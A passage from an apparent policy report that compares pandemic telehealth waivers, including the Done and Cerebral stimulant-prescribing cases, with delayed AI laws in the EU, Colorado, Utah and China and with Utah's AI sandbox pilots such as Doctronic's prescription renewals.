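To find customers, the company spent more than $40 million on social media advertising, much of it suggesting to people who were struggling to concentrate in the pandemic that they had ADHD. It also bought search advertisements aimed at people trying to get Adderall without a prescription.

Done's new customers had a first appointment less than half as long as a normal psychiatric examination. The company pressed its clinicians to diagnose ADHD and prescribe stimulants even when they doubted the diagnosis. It fired or refused to hire clinicians who would not comply.

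The telehealth company Done paid nurse practitioners up to $60,000 a month to refill prescriptions and nothing for follow-up care, which rewarded speed. Some signed a prescription every 30 seconds.

Refills were almost automatic. Each month the system generated a message that the patient wanted more, and a clinician signed. Some patients went years without seeing a clinician. Prescriptions continued while patients were in involuntary psychiatric care, and in some cases after they had died. Brody prescribed 394,324 stimulant pills to 6,559 people he had never evaluated, or about 60 pills each. Three mothers testified that Done ignored their warnings to stop prescribing to their children.

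Done also deceived insurers to get them to pay for the drugs, falsely stating that it used urine tests and that patients had already tried other medicines. When news organisations began asking questions in 2022 and large pharmacy chains blocked Done's prescriptions, Ruthia He set up a second company to get around the blocks. After a grand jury demanded documents, she deleted some, told employees to do the same and moved operations to China.

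On 7 July 2026, the judge sentenced He to six years in prison and Brody to two, and fined each $1 million. The IRS said the scheme involved more than 37 million pills and $12.3 million in insurance payments, slightly below the 40 million pills and $14 million that the DEA had announced after the verdict. A pill count does not show how many of the patients had ADHD. The Justice Department has also indicted the company and its medical practice.

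Done depended on the 2020 flexibility to recruit strangers across the country through social media, and could hardly have grown so fast if each customer had first needed an in-person examination. But the DEA's March 2020 letters never allowed the rest of its conduct. They required a video consultation and a legitimate medical purpose, and prosecutors relied on drug and fraud laws that had applied throughout. The old in-person rule would have slowed Done's recruitment but had little effect on its refills.

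The DEA helped investigate Done, so it knew what abuse of remote prescribing could look like. But when its administrator signed the fourth extension four weeks after the verdict, the agency still gave no estimate of how many other companies operated similarly.

### Cerebral

Cerebral, an online mental health company, had a similar weakness but a much milder outcome. It raised hundreds of millions of dollars during the pandemic, according to Healthcare Dive, and regulators concluded that it had exploited the telehealth flexibilities to prescribe more stimulants and keep its patients. Between February 2021 and October 2022, it used internal measures to raise prescribing, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Telehealth company to pay $3.6M for encouraging distribution of controlled substances*. Arnall Golden Gregory's *When Telehealth Prescribing Becomes Drug Trafficking* notes that the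 company admitted setting targets for prescription rates and offering financial incentives.

In November 2024 Cerebral signed a non-prosecution agreement, which means prosecutors will not bring criminal charges if the company keeps to the terms. It agreed to pay just over $3.6 million, and the government deferred a further $2.9 million fine because Cerebral could not afford it. In a separate civil case over patient privacy and cancellation practices, the company agreed to about $5 million in refunds and a $10 million penalty, of which it has to pay only $2 million, according to the Justice Department.

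Both companies used money to influence what should have been a medical decision. Done's executives also lied to insurers and destroyed evidence, which probably explains much of the difference in outcome. But the Cerebral agreement looks like a weak deterrent. Even if the company raised only $200 million, the $3.6 million was less than 2 percent of that.

The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory concludes that a licensed clinician's signature on each prescription may not protect the platform behind it. Regulators have to rely heavily on that threat of liability because the DEA dropped its proposed registration for platforms.

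### What the takedown totals can and cannot show

Each year the Justice Department announces a "national takedown", a large group of health fraud charges brought by prosecutors around the country. CMS's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025) gives the 2025 total as 324 defendants and $14.6 billion in intended losses. RISE's *National health care fraud takedown* lists 49 of those defendants (15 percent) and $1.17 billion of the losses (8 percent) under "telemedicine and genetic testing". Genetic testing accounts for some of both figures.

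DOL-OIG's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026) reports $6.5 billion in false claims but gives no separate total for telemedicine. It explicitly mentions telemedicine only once, when it reports the capture of a fugitive from a $1.2 billion scheme that prosecutors had charged earlier. HHS-OIG's *2026 National Health Care Fraud Takedown* (2026) lists a telehealth case in which Aptihealth, a company in New York State, agreed to pay $300,000 over allegations that included billing for visits patients had missed.

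One criminal organisation accounted for over $10 billion of the 2025 total, mainly through false claims for urinary catheters and other equipment. Without it, the 2025 total would have been smaller than the 2026 one, so the drop of more than half between the two years does not show that fraud fell by that much.

The totals usually count what defendants billed, and Medicare often pays much less. The charges are allegations, and many concern conduct from years earlier. Similar cases can also fall into different categories. One of the 2026 cases involves a Pennsylvania group that allegedly let patients refill Schedule II prescriptions through a voicemail line without speaking to anyone. That closely resembles Done's refill system, but prosecutors listed the case under illegal opioid distribution.

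The main problem with using charges to measure fraud is that they depend on detection as well as on how much fraud occurs. Suppose Medicare pays for 10 million remote visits. Prosecutors would bring charges over 10,000 of them if 1 percent were fraudulent and they charged 10 percent of those, or if 10 percent were fraudulent and they charged 1 percent of those. A takedown total therefore can't show how common fraud is without a good estimate of the share of fraudulent visits that lead to charges, and nobody has one.

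### Was fraud rare or hard to see?

The optimistic reading is that fraud was rare and that existing law dealt with it. The Council for Quality Respiratory Care, an industry group, argued in 2022 that the small number of high-risk clinicians was a reason to extend the flexibilities, HME News reported. The sample of 110 visits and the similar error rates for remote and in-person therapy also support this reading. The Done executives went to prison under existing laws.

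On a pessimistic reading, the government was poorly placed to find fraud. It had paused claim reviews in the year HHS-OIG studied, could not tell which claims came from telehealth companies, and set thresholds that only extreme billing would cross. Done's case is also less of a success for existing law than the criminal sentences suggest. The company had been prescribing under the pandemic rules for about two years when journalists and pharmacies raised the alarm in 2022, and the convictions came more than three years after that.

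Large-scale fraud in Medicare telehealth billing seems unlikely. Two random samples showed no sign that billing for remote visits was much worse than for in-person ones, and widespread cheating would probably have left more traces in the claims data that investigators routinely search. But the samples come from 2020 and early 2021, when most clinicians used telehealth out of necessity, so they are weak evidence about companies that have since built their business around it.

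There is no comparable evidence for controlled drugs, because nobody has drawn a random sample of remote prescriptions and checked whether each patient needed the drug. The known cases came to light through press reports, pharmacists, and complaints from former employees or families, so a smaller company that advertised less could have gone unnoticed.

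## AI laws with postponed start dates or expiry dates

Telehealth waivers suspend existing rules, whereas legislators who want to give AI companies more time have mostly adopted new rules and then postponed their start dates. The European Union did this in July 2026 with the central part of its AI Act. Colorado postponed the first broad state AI law in the United States, then repealed it before it took effect. Expiry dates are rarer in AI law. Utah put one on part of its 2024 act and has extended it once, while China called its 2023 rules for generative AI "interim" but set no end date.

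| Law | First date | Later dates | Default if nobody acts again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Start on 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | The duties start to bind |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Start on 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | The duties start to bind |
| Colorado's 2024 AI act | Start in February 2026 | 30 June 2026, then repeal | A narrower law starts on 1 January 2027 |
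| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act | End on 1 May 2025 | 1 July 2027 | The state's AI office closes, but disclosure duties continue |

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. The EU postponed the requirements that companies selling these systems manage their risks, document how they work, allow for human oversight and monitor them in use.

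In November 2025 the Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to amend several laws at once. It wanted the start date for the duties on high-risk AI systems to depend on whether technical standards and guidance were ready, with a latest possible date for each group of systems. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, chose fixed dates instead. Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June.

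The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone AI systems were originally due to start. The regulation postponed those duties by sixteen months and the duties for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys by twelve months.

Much of the AI Act kept its original start dates. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, lists the bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, among the parts that already applied and still do. The first eight bans, which include social scoring and emotion recognition at work, took effect in February 2025. Most transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned, though companies whose generative AI was already on sale had until 2 December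 to mark its output as artificial. The omnibus also added a ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

### Missing standards and missing authorities

In the regulation's preamble, legislators gave two main reasons for the delay. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, and many governments had not set up the authorities that would supervise those systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, describes both problems.

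A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without a standard, each company has to work out for itself what, say, adequate accuracy means for a CV filter, and defend its answer if a regulator disagrees. According to the preamble, keeping the original start date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, puts more weight on the missing authorities. She points out that the standards are voluntary, since companies can show compliance in other ways, but the law cannot work without national enforcers. If she is right, governments have gained more time by being late in doing their own part. The DEA was in a similar position in December 2025, when it skipped public comment because of a deadline it had set itself.

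A shortage of outside assessors is a better reason for delaying some duties than others. Under the AI Act, some systems need approval from an independent body before sale, so companies can't legally launch new ones if there are too few such bodies. That would be a cliff much like the one telehealth patients faced. But the only stand-alone systems on the regulation's list for outside assessment are biometric ones, such as facial recognition. A company selling CV-sorting software generally doesn't need an outside assessor, so the shortage can't justify the delay to its duties.

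Defenders of the delay stress legal certainty. In a statement that the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) republished as *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council promised greater certainty and more even application of the rules across the EU. This is reasonable, because if the duties had started in August 2026, a company could have faced active supervision in one country and none in the next.

Consumer and civil liberties groups reply that this certainty leaves the public worse off. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several organisations, calls the delay "not a neutral administrative step" and criticises the lack of a proper impact assessment. The European consumer organisation BEUC raised a more practical objection in *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026), warning that people would deal with AI in hiring, credit scoring and insurance for longer without the safeguards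 they had been promised.

Vera Lúcia Raposo objects for a different reason in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), where she argues that the AI Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that its problems come from its design. A single standard meant to serve healthcare, policing and education may suit one field and be nearly useless in another. She thinks some companies may still be waiting for a usable standard when the new date arrives.

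Raposo and the civil liberties groups disagree about whether the AI Act is too strict, but neither thinks extra time will fix it. Whether it does depends mostly on the standards bodies and national governments. The Commission is already behind on another part, the public register of high-risk systems. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission will set up the register only in the second half of 2027, perhaps just months before the duties begin.

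Anticipating a further delay, BEUC (2026) asked legislators during the negotiations to make the postponement "unconditional and non-renewable". They made it unconditional by fixing the dates, but they could not really have made it non-renewable, because a later Parliament and Council can amend those dates.

### Systems that may never have to comply

The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. The cut-off for stand-alone systems was originally August 2026. The omnibus postponed both the start date and the cut-off by sixteen months, so systems that companies launch in that period are also exempt.

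The exemption covers a type of system, not just the copies already sold. A company that sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can sell the same tool to thousands of employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it does not change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

Caroli notes in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that such a hiring system could stay outside the AI Act indefinitely. In the same article, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament, warns that companies now have a reason to rush their riskiest systems to market, since those carry the most duties.

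How much this matters depends on how often companies redesign their systems and on what regulators count as a significant change. If 30 percent of the exempt systems changed significantly each year, about 34 percent would still be exempt after three years. If regulators read the phrase narrowly and only 5 percent a year qualified, about 86 percent would be. AI products change quickly, which makes the higher rate more likely, but many updates may not count as changes to the design. The exemption also gives companies a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the system safer.

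The DEA's buprenorphine rules had a similar weakness, because prescribers could avoid them in 2026 by relying on the temporary flexibility. In both cases, the start date is a poor indicator of how many people the rule will protect. Unlike the DEA's temporary authority, the EU exemption for private companies has no end date.

### Colorado's delays and repeal

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. It covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it but expressed reservations, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators tried and failed to amend the law in 2025, then postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

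Colorado's 2024 AI act will not take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). On 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act's postponed start date, Governor Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to start on 1 January 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI covered | Systems that are a "substantial factor" in important decisions | Systems that "materially influence" them |
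| Internal checks | Impact assessments and risk-management programmes | None |
| Rules from the attorney general | Optional | Mandatory |
| Liability | Joint, so one company can owe the full amount | Shared according to fault |

The comparison comes from Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Colorado's new law replaces the internal checks with notices and explanations to people of decisions that AI helped to make. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) likens this approach to the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs what Americans can learn about the credit reports lenders use to judge them.

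The start date of Colorado's AI act has moved back only about eleven months, but what the act will require has changed more. Colorado dropped the impact assessments before any company had to complete one under the act, so nobody learned what they would have cost or whether they would have caught discrimination.

AlgorithmWatch warns that powerful companies can use the wait before a law applies to try again to weaken it. Colorado's 2024 act, which industry criticised heavily, seems to fit this pattern, but weak support for the law may have caused both its delay and its repeal. The governor had doubts from the start, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad support for the replacement in both parties.

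The January date is also uncertain. The attorney general has to adopt rules on the required disclosures by the day the law starts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. In June 2026, LawFuel, a legal news site, reported that enforcement depended on those rules and that a court stay was holding up the attorney general's action. It also reported that it was unclear whether the law would survive a challenge from the Trump administration, which wants federal policy to override state AI laws. Colorado's law could therefore take effect in January before anyone enforces it.

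### Utah's expiry date

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect on 1 May 2024 with a repeal date one year later. In March 2025, the state legislature passed two bills that extended the date to 1 July 2027. One of them, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), changed only that date and contains no findings about how the act had worked. The act had been in effect for less than eleven months, so there was little experience to review.

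The other bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), also changed when businesses must disclose their use of generative AI to consumers. A business must do so if a customer clearly asks. Members of licensed professions, such as nurses and accountants, must do so without being asked, but now only in "high-risk" conversations, for example when the AI collects health data or gives financial advice. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500.

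These disclosure duties are in a new chapter of Utah's code, Chapter 75. The repeal date applies only to Chapter 72, which sets up the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its programme for testing AI under relaxed rules. Unless legislators act before July 2027, the office and the programme will end and the disclosure duties will continue. Chapter 75 would then refer to a definition of AI in a repealed chapter, because it takes its definition from Chapter 72.

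Utah made a narrower safeguard permanent and kept an expiry date on the office that studies AI. In Medicare's mental health rules, by contrast, the permission is permanent and Congress keeps postponing the safeguard.

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires the office to report to a legislative committee each year before 30 November on what the testing programme found, which agreements the office signed with companies, and what legislation it recommends. That is more review than Congress required for most of its telehealth extensions. But the office does not have to report whether the disclosure duties help consumers or how many businesses comply. The November 2026 report is the last one due before legislators meet in early 2027 for their final regular session before the repeal date. It should help them decide whether to keep the testing programme, but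 not whether the disclosure duties are worth keeping.

### China's interim measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. They took effect that August and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to research or tools that companies use only internally. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

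"Interim" suggests that a fuller set of rules will follow, but the measures contain no expiry date and no scheduled review. They continue until the agencies replace or withdraw them, so in that respect they are closer to permanent rules than Medicare's waivers are. This avoids lapses, but officials have no deadline for explaining whether the rules are working.

### How deferrals compare with telehealth waivers

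| | Telehealth waivers | Postponed AI duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What an extension does | Keeps a service available | Keeps a protection from starting |
| Who feels a missed deadline first | Patients and clinics | Companies that sell or use the AI |
| Who bears the risk of an extension | Taxpayers, and people harmed by poor care or diverted drugs | People whom the AI judges wrongly |
| Evidence about the rule in question | Years of use before 2020 | None, because nobody has had to comply |

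Patients who lose a video appointment know it immediately, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty CV filter may never learn that software was involved. The European Commission says in its account of the AI Act that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove. People in this position are unlikely to write to their representatives about a regulation's start or expiry date.

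Postponing a duty to inform people makes this worse, because it also delays when they could learn that they have something to complain about. Colorado's replacement law drops impact assessments but may still help with this problem. If people start to receive notices in 2027 that AI helped to turn them down for a flat or a loan, some will object, and the law could gain defenders that the 2024 act never had.

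Companies know the dates, can estimate their compliance costs and have the staff to lobby. Soares cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl in which 69 percent of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with non-governmental organisations. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl both campaign against corporate lobbying, and a count of meetings doesn't show who influenced the Commission. The imbalance is still what we would expect if the people a delay harms are harder to organise than those it helps.

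The new ban on sexual images fits the same explanation. BEUC links the ban to a scandal over Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, which users had used to produce thousands of sexualised images of women and children. The victims could see the harm, and legislators added the ban to the same law that postponed protection for job applicants. Another explanation is that a ban on one kind of image needs fewer technical standards than a set of duties for every high-risk system, so it was easier to start quickly.

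Organisations can still speak for people who never notice an AI system. AlgorithmWatch reports that the Commission proposed ending the public registration of systems that companies themselves classify as not high-risk, and that the final law kept it but required less information. Campaigners therefore had some influence, though far less than telehealth's supporters, who had clinics, patients and most of Congress on their side.

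Both kinds of extension were also bundled with other measures. Congress put every Medicare extension into a spending bill. Caroli points out that the Commission could have changed the AI Act's dates in a separate amendment, which might have passed within a couple of months. It put them in the omnibus instead, so anyone who wanted certainty before August 2026 also had a reason to accept the rest of the package. The package included looser duties on staff training and the removal of most AI in machinery from the act's direct scope.

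### Where the comparison breaks down

When Medicare's waivers lapsed, the 2019 rules came back, and researchers could measure what happened to video visits. Most AI systems had no earlier AI-specific rules to return to. If the omnibus had missed its deadline, companies would have faced duties that no one had enforced, and some countries had no regulator to enforce them. The disruption might have been milder than when the waivers lapsed, since a company can keep selling software while it waits for an inspector, but a Medicare clinic can't easily keep working without pay. It might also have been worse for careful companies, which would have spent money on complying while their rivals risked not complying.

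Existing laws still protect people while an AI duty is postponed. An employer who uses AI to discriminate is still breaking discrimination law, and EU data protection law still applies to the personal information that a system uses. Under Utah's 2025 bill, a business that breaks the state's consumer protection laws can't defend itself by blaming generative AI. In telehealth, prosecutors likewise convicted Done's executives under drug and fraud laws that the waivers hadn't changed.

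The Commission thinks existing law gives "some protection" but not enough for the particular problems of AI. The gap is probably widest where people can't tell that a system affected them, because most existing laws depend on someone suspecting a breach and complaining. A patient who thinks an online clinic prescribed carelessly can show a regulator a name, a prescription and a pharmacy record, while a rejected applicant usually has only the rejection to show.

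## AI sandboxes and waivers

A regulatory sandbox exempts only the companies it admits and requires them to report their results, whereas postponing an AI law exempts every company the law covers. Utah's programme is the closest parallel to the telehealth waivers. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled Utah patients' requests to renew their prescriptions, a job that state law reserves for licensed clinicians.

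### From application to exit in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the Department of Commerce, runs the state's AI sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company in any field can apply if a Utah rule stands in the way of its AI product. The company describes the product, its intended users and the rule. Outside clinicians review plans for medical products, and a working group from the state's medical licensing board now comments on them too. Most applicants have to revise their plans several times.

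The office can relax a rule only if the agency that enforces it, usually the Division of Professional Licensing, also signs the agreement. The agreement sets the limits of the test, the safeguards and the figures the company must report, and the office audits the company during the test.

Either side can end the test at any time, for any reason. Otherwise, the first term lasts up to 12 months. Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, but the office now grants up to two, so a test can last up to three years. When the agreement expires, the old rule applies to the company again. Only the legislature or the agency responsible can change the rule for everyone else.

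### What Utah allowed Doctronic to do

Doctronic and the state signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) on 23 and 24 October 2025. In it, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to the terms. The state is exercising enforcement discretion through a contract with one company.

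The agreement also makes two less obvious concessions. The division will not discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is being its named prescriber. Doctronic's system also does not have to produce the medical record that Utah's telehealth law requires for each patient, although the company must log every decision the system makes. Patients keep their right to sue. In its public answers, the office describes the licensing standards for clinicians in these tests as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the first concession.

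A patient who wants a renewal first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. The system sends unclear cases to a doctor, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for one at any point.

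The list covers about 190 common drugs, including blood pressure pills, statins, metformin for diabetes, antidepressants, inhalers and contraceptives. It excludes injections and controlled substances, so the DEA's rules on remote prescribing do not apply. The excluded drugs include the stimulants that made Done's automatic refills so dangerous.

Doctors' involvement falls in three phases.

| Phase | Cases in the signed agreement | Review by doctors |
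| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

The 250 cases, spread over 190 drugs, average little more than one per drug. The office has since tightened the rule, so each group of medicines now leaves phase 1 separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine or so classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will check more than 2,000 renewals in advance. Doctronic's founders already described the rule this way at launch, telling Fortune (2026) that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category.

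Doctronic must report every month how many requests its system accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any patient harm it learns of. Medicare never required similar reports from clinics using its telehealth waivers. But a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital and never tell Doctronic, so an absence of reported harm is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

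The agreement also lists what the company must measure but sets no pass mark. Utah was stricter with its next prescribing test, in which the company Legion Health renews some psychiatric drugs. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, clinicians must agree with Legion's system on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on at least 99 percent of the next 1,000.

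### The first five months of results

In May 2026, the state published figures for Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests.

| System's decision | Requests | First doctor agreed | First doctor disagreed |
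| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Refer to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought the referral overcautious |

The first doctor agreed with the system about 85 percent of the time overall and 91 percent of the time when it recommended a renewal. The state also reported that 97 percent of recommended renewals were found appropriate by either the first or a second doctor.

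That last figure is generous because the second doctor reviewed only the renewals the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. If the second doctor had also reviewed the renewals the first approved, and had questioned 9 percent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 percent of all renewals. Even 97 percent would fall short of Legion's threshold, although the two companies handle different drugs and may count agreement differently.

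In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, the office's director, Zach Boyd, reported that clinicians agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. The system also erred towards caution, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office was in no hurry to change that. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would make it more convenient, but the five-month figures would then be a poor guide to the tuned version.

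The doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, the reviewing doctor would probably not find out. So the figures are better evidence that the system draws reasonable conclusions from its notes than that the notes are complete.

About three months after launch, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, though the office thought the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

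### What doctors objected to

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the test only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the test immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new side effect, and that patients who skip this review can stay on outdated treatment for years.

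The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. This was all true of phase 1, but the board was mainly worried about the later phases, in which the system would act first.

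*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the five-member board of AI specialists overseeing the test in July included no doctors.

In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, wrote to the licensing board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It warned that agreement rates alone could not provide that evidence. The college also raised "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. If Doctronic's reviewers could see the system's recommendations, this bias would raise the agreement rate that the state uses to judge it.

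Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, wrote in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), that the test has meaningful safeguards. But TechTarget reports that she found the contract unclear about who is liable for injuries and warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a system after it is accepted without facing the same scrutiny again. Eric Bressman, whose earlier study measured what patients lost when states ended their licence waivers, wants common standards for AI that practises medicine, similar to those for training and licensing doctors.

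On 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded to the criticism by proposing new terms for the test in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctronic's published terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice disclaimer deleted and the cap lifted for renewals. Doctronic had told Fortune in January that it had malpractice insurance for its AI, yet the disclaimer was still in its terms four months later.

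The office also considered requiring Doctronic to see a patient's full health records. It decided that the company only had to recommend that patients share them or have a free telehealth visit, and record why a patient declined. A strict requirement would have shut out many of the people the service is meant to help, since by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without those records.

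The office's other reason, that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most, was weaker. In the same memo, the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list and requiring recent laboratory tests for patients on four other listed drugs: two blood thinners, an antiplatelet drug and a blood pressure pill. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned drugs of these kinds. Flecainide has since come off the list, as has butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

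### The position in late 2026

Doctors were still reviewing every renewal about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare, although the company had told Perrone in July that it expected to move to full automation soon. The first 12 months of the agreement ended in October 2026. In its public answers, the office still gives the term as October 2025 to October 2026 and says that the agreement does not renew automatically and that the office decides whether to continue it.

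If the office let the test end, the effect on patients would be mild compared with the telemedicine cliff. A prescription renewal lasts 90 days at most, the drugs are common, and Doctronic already sells video visits with its own doctors for $39. This makes the test a good candidate for a temporary waiver that ends on schedule.

Meanwhile the programme has grown. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that three new medical pilots had been approved by early October. One, from Nolla Health, goes beyond renewals and lets an AI system write first prescriptions for acne creams. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes the stages. A doctor approves prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily.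 After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The pilot runs to 5 October 2027, three months after the law behind the sandbox is due to expire.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA clearance. The same question applies to Doctronic. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene. Utah's tests therefore depend on a written state waiver with an end date and on an informed guess that the FDA will not intervene, though the agency could change its position at any time.

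### How other sandboxes compare

The law firm Hooper Lundy lists Texas, Arizona and Delaware among the other states with sandboxes. The table compares Utah's sandbox with four larger schemes, two of which are still proposals. It is based on the EU AI Act as amended in July 2026, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, Senator Ted Cruz's September 2025 bill for a federal SANDBOX Act, and the British government's October 2025 call for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab".

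| Programme | Length | Renewals | Data required | Publication of results | Exit rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utah | Up to 12 months | Up to two, of 12 months each | Monthly reports | Agreements online, yearly report to legislators | The old rule applies again |
| EU AI Act | A period that suits the project | The national authority may extend it | Whatever the sandbox plan sets | Yearly reports by authorities; a company's exit report only if both sides agree | The system must meet the act before sale, and the exit report can help to show that it does |
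| Texas | Up to 36 months | For good cause | Quarterly reports on performance, risks and feedback | Yearly report to legislators | The waived laws apply again |
| SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Two years | Up to four, for ten years in all | Reports of harm within 72 hours | Yearly report to Congress | The waived rule applies again unless someone has changed it |
| UK AI Growth Lab (proposed) | Limited, with no figure set | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Ministers could make successful changes permanent |

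An EU sandbox mainly offers supervision and advice. National authorities will not fine a company that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but the company still has to compensate anyone it harms. Texas and the SANDBOX Act go further by suspending legal requirements.

The EU's sandboxes are also late. The AI Act originally required each country to have at least one by 2 August 2026, the day the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start. A country that opened its sandbox on the last permitted day would have had no time to learn from it before those duties began. The omnibus moved the sandbox deadline to 2 August 2027 and postponed the duties, which would give such a country only four months.

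Waivers under the SANDBOX Act could last ten years, longer than the telehealth flexibilities have lasted so far. Few AI products stay the same for that long, so a company could end up using its waiver for a system very different from the one the agency assessed. But the bill would require a new decision every two years, while the Texas law sets no limit on extensions for good cause.

The British government suggested a quicker route for making a successful relaxation of the rules permanent under its proposed Growth Lab. In the other programmes, the ordinary rule returns unless legislators or the responsible agency change it through the usual process. The quicker route would avoid repeated extensions like those of Medicare's telehealth waivers, but the result would depend heavily on how ministers define success.

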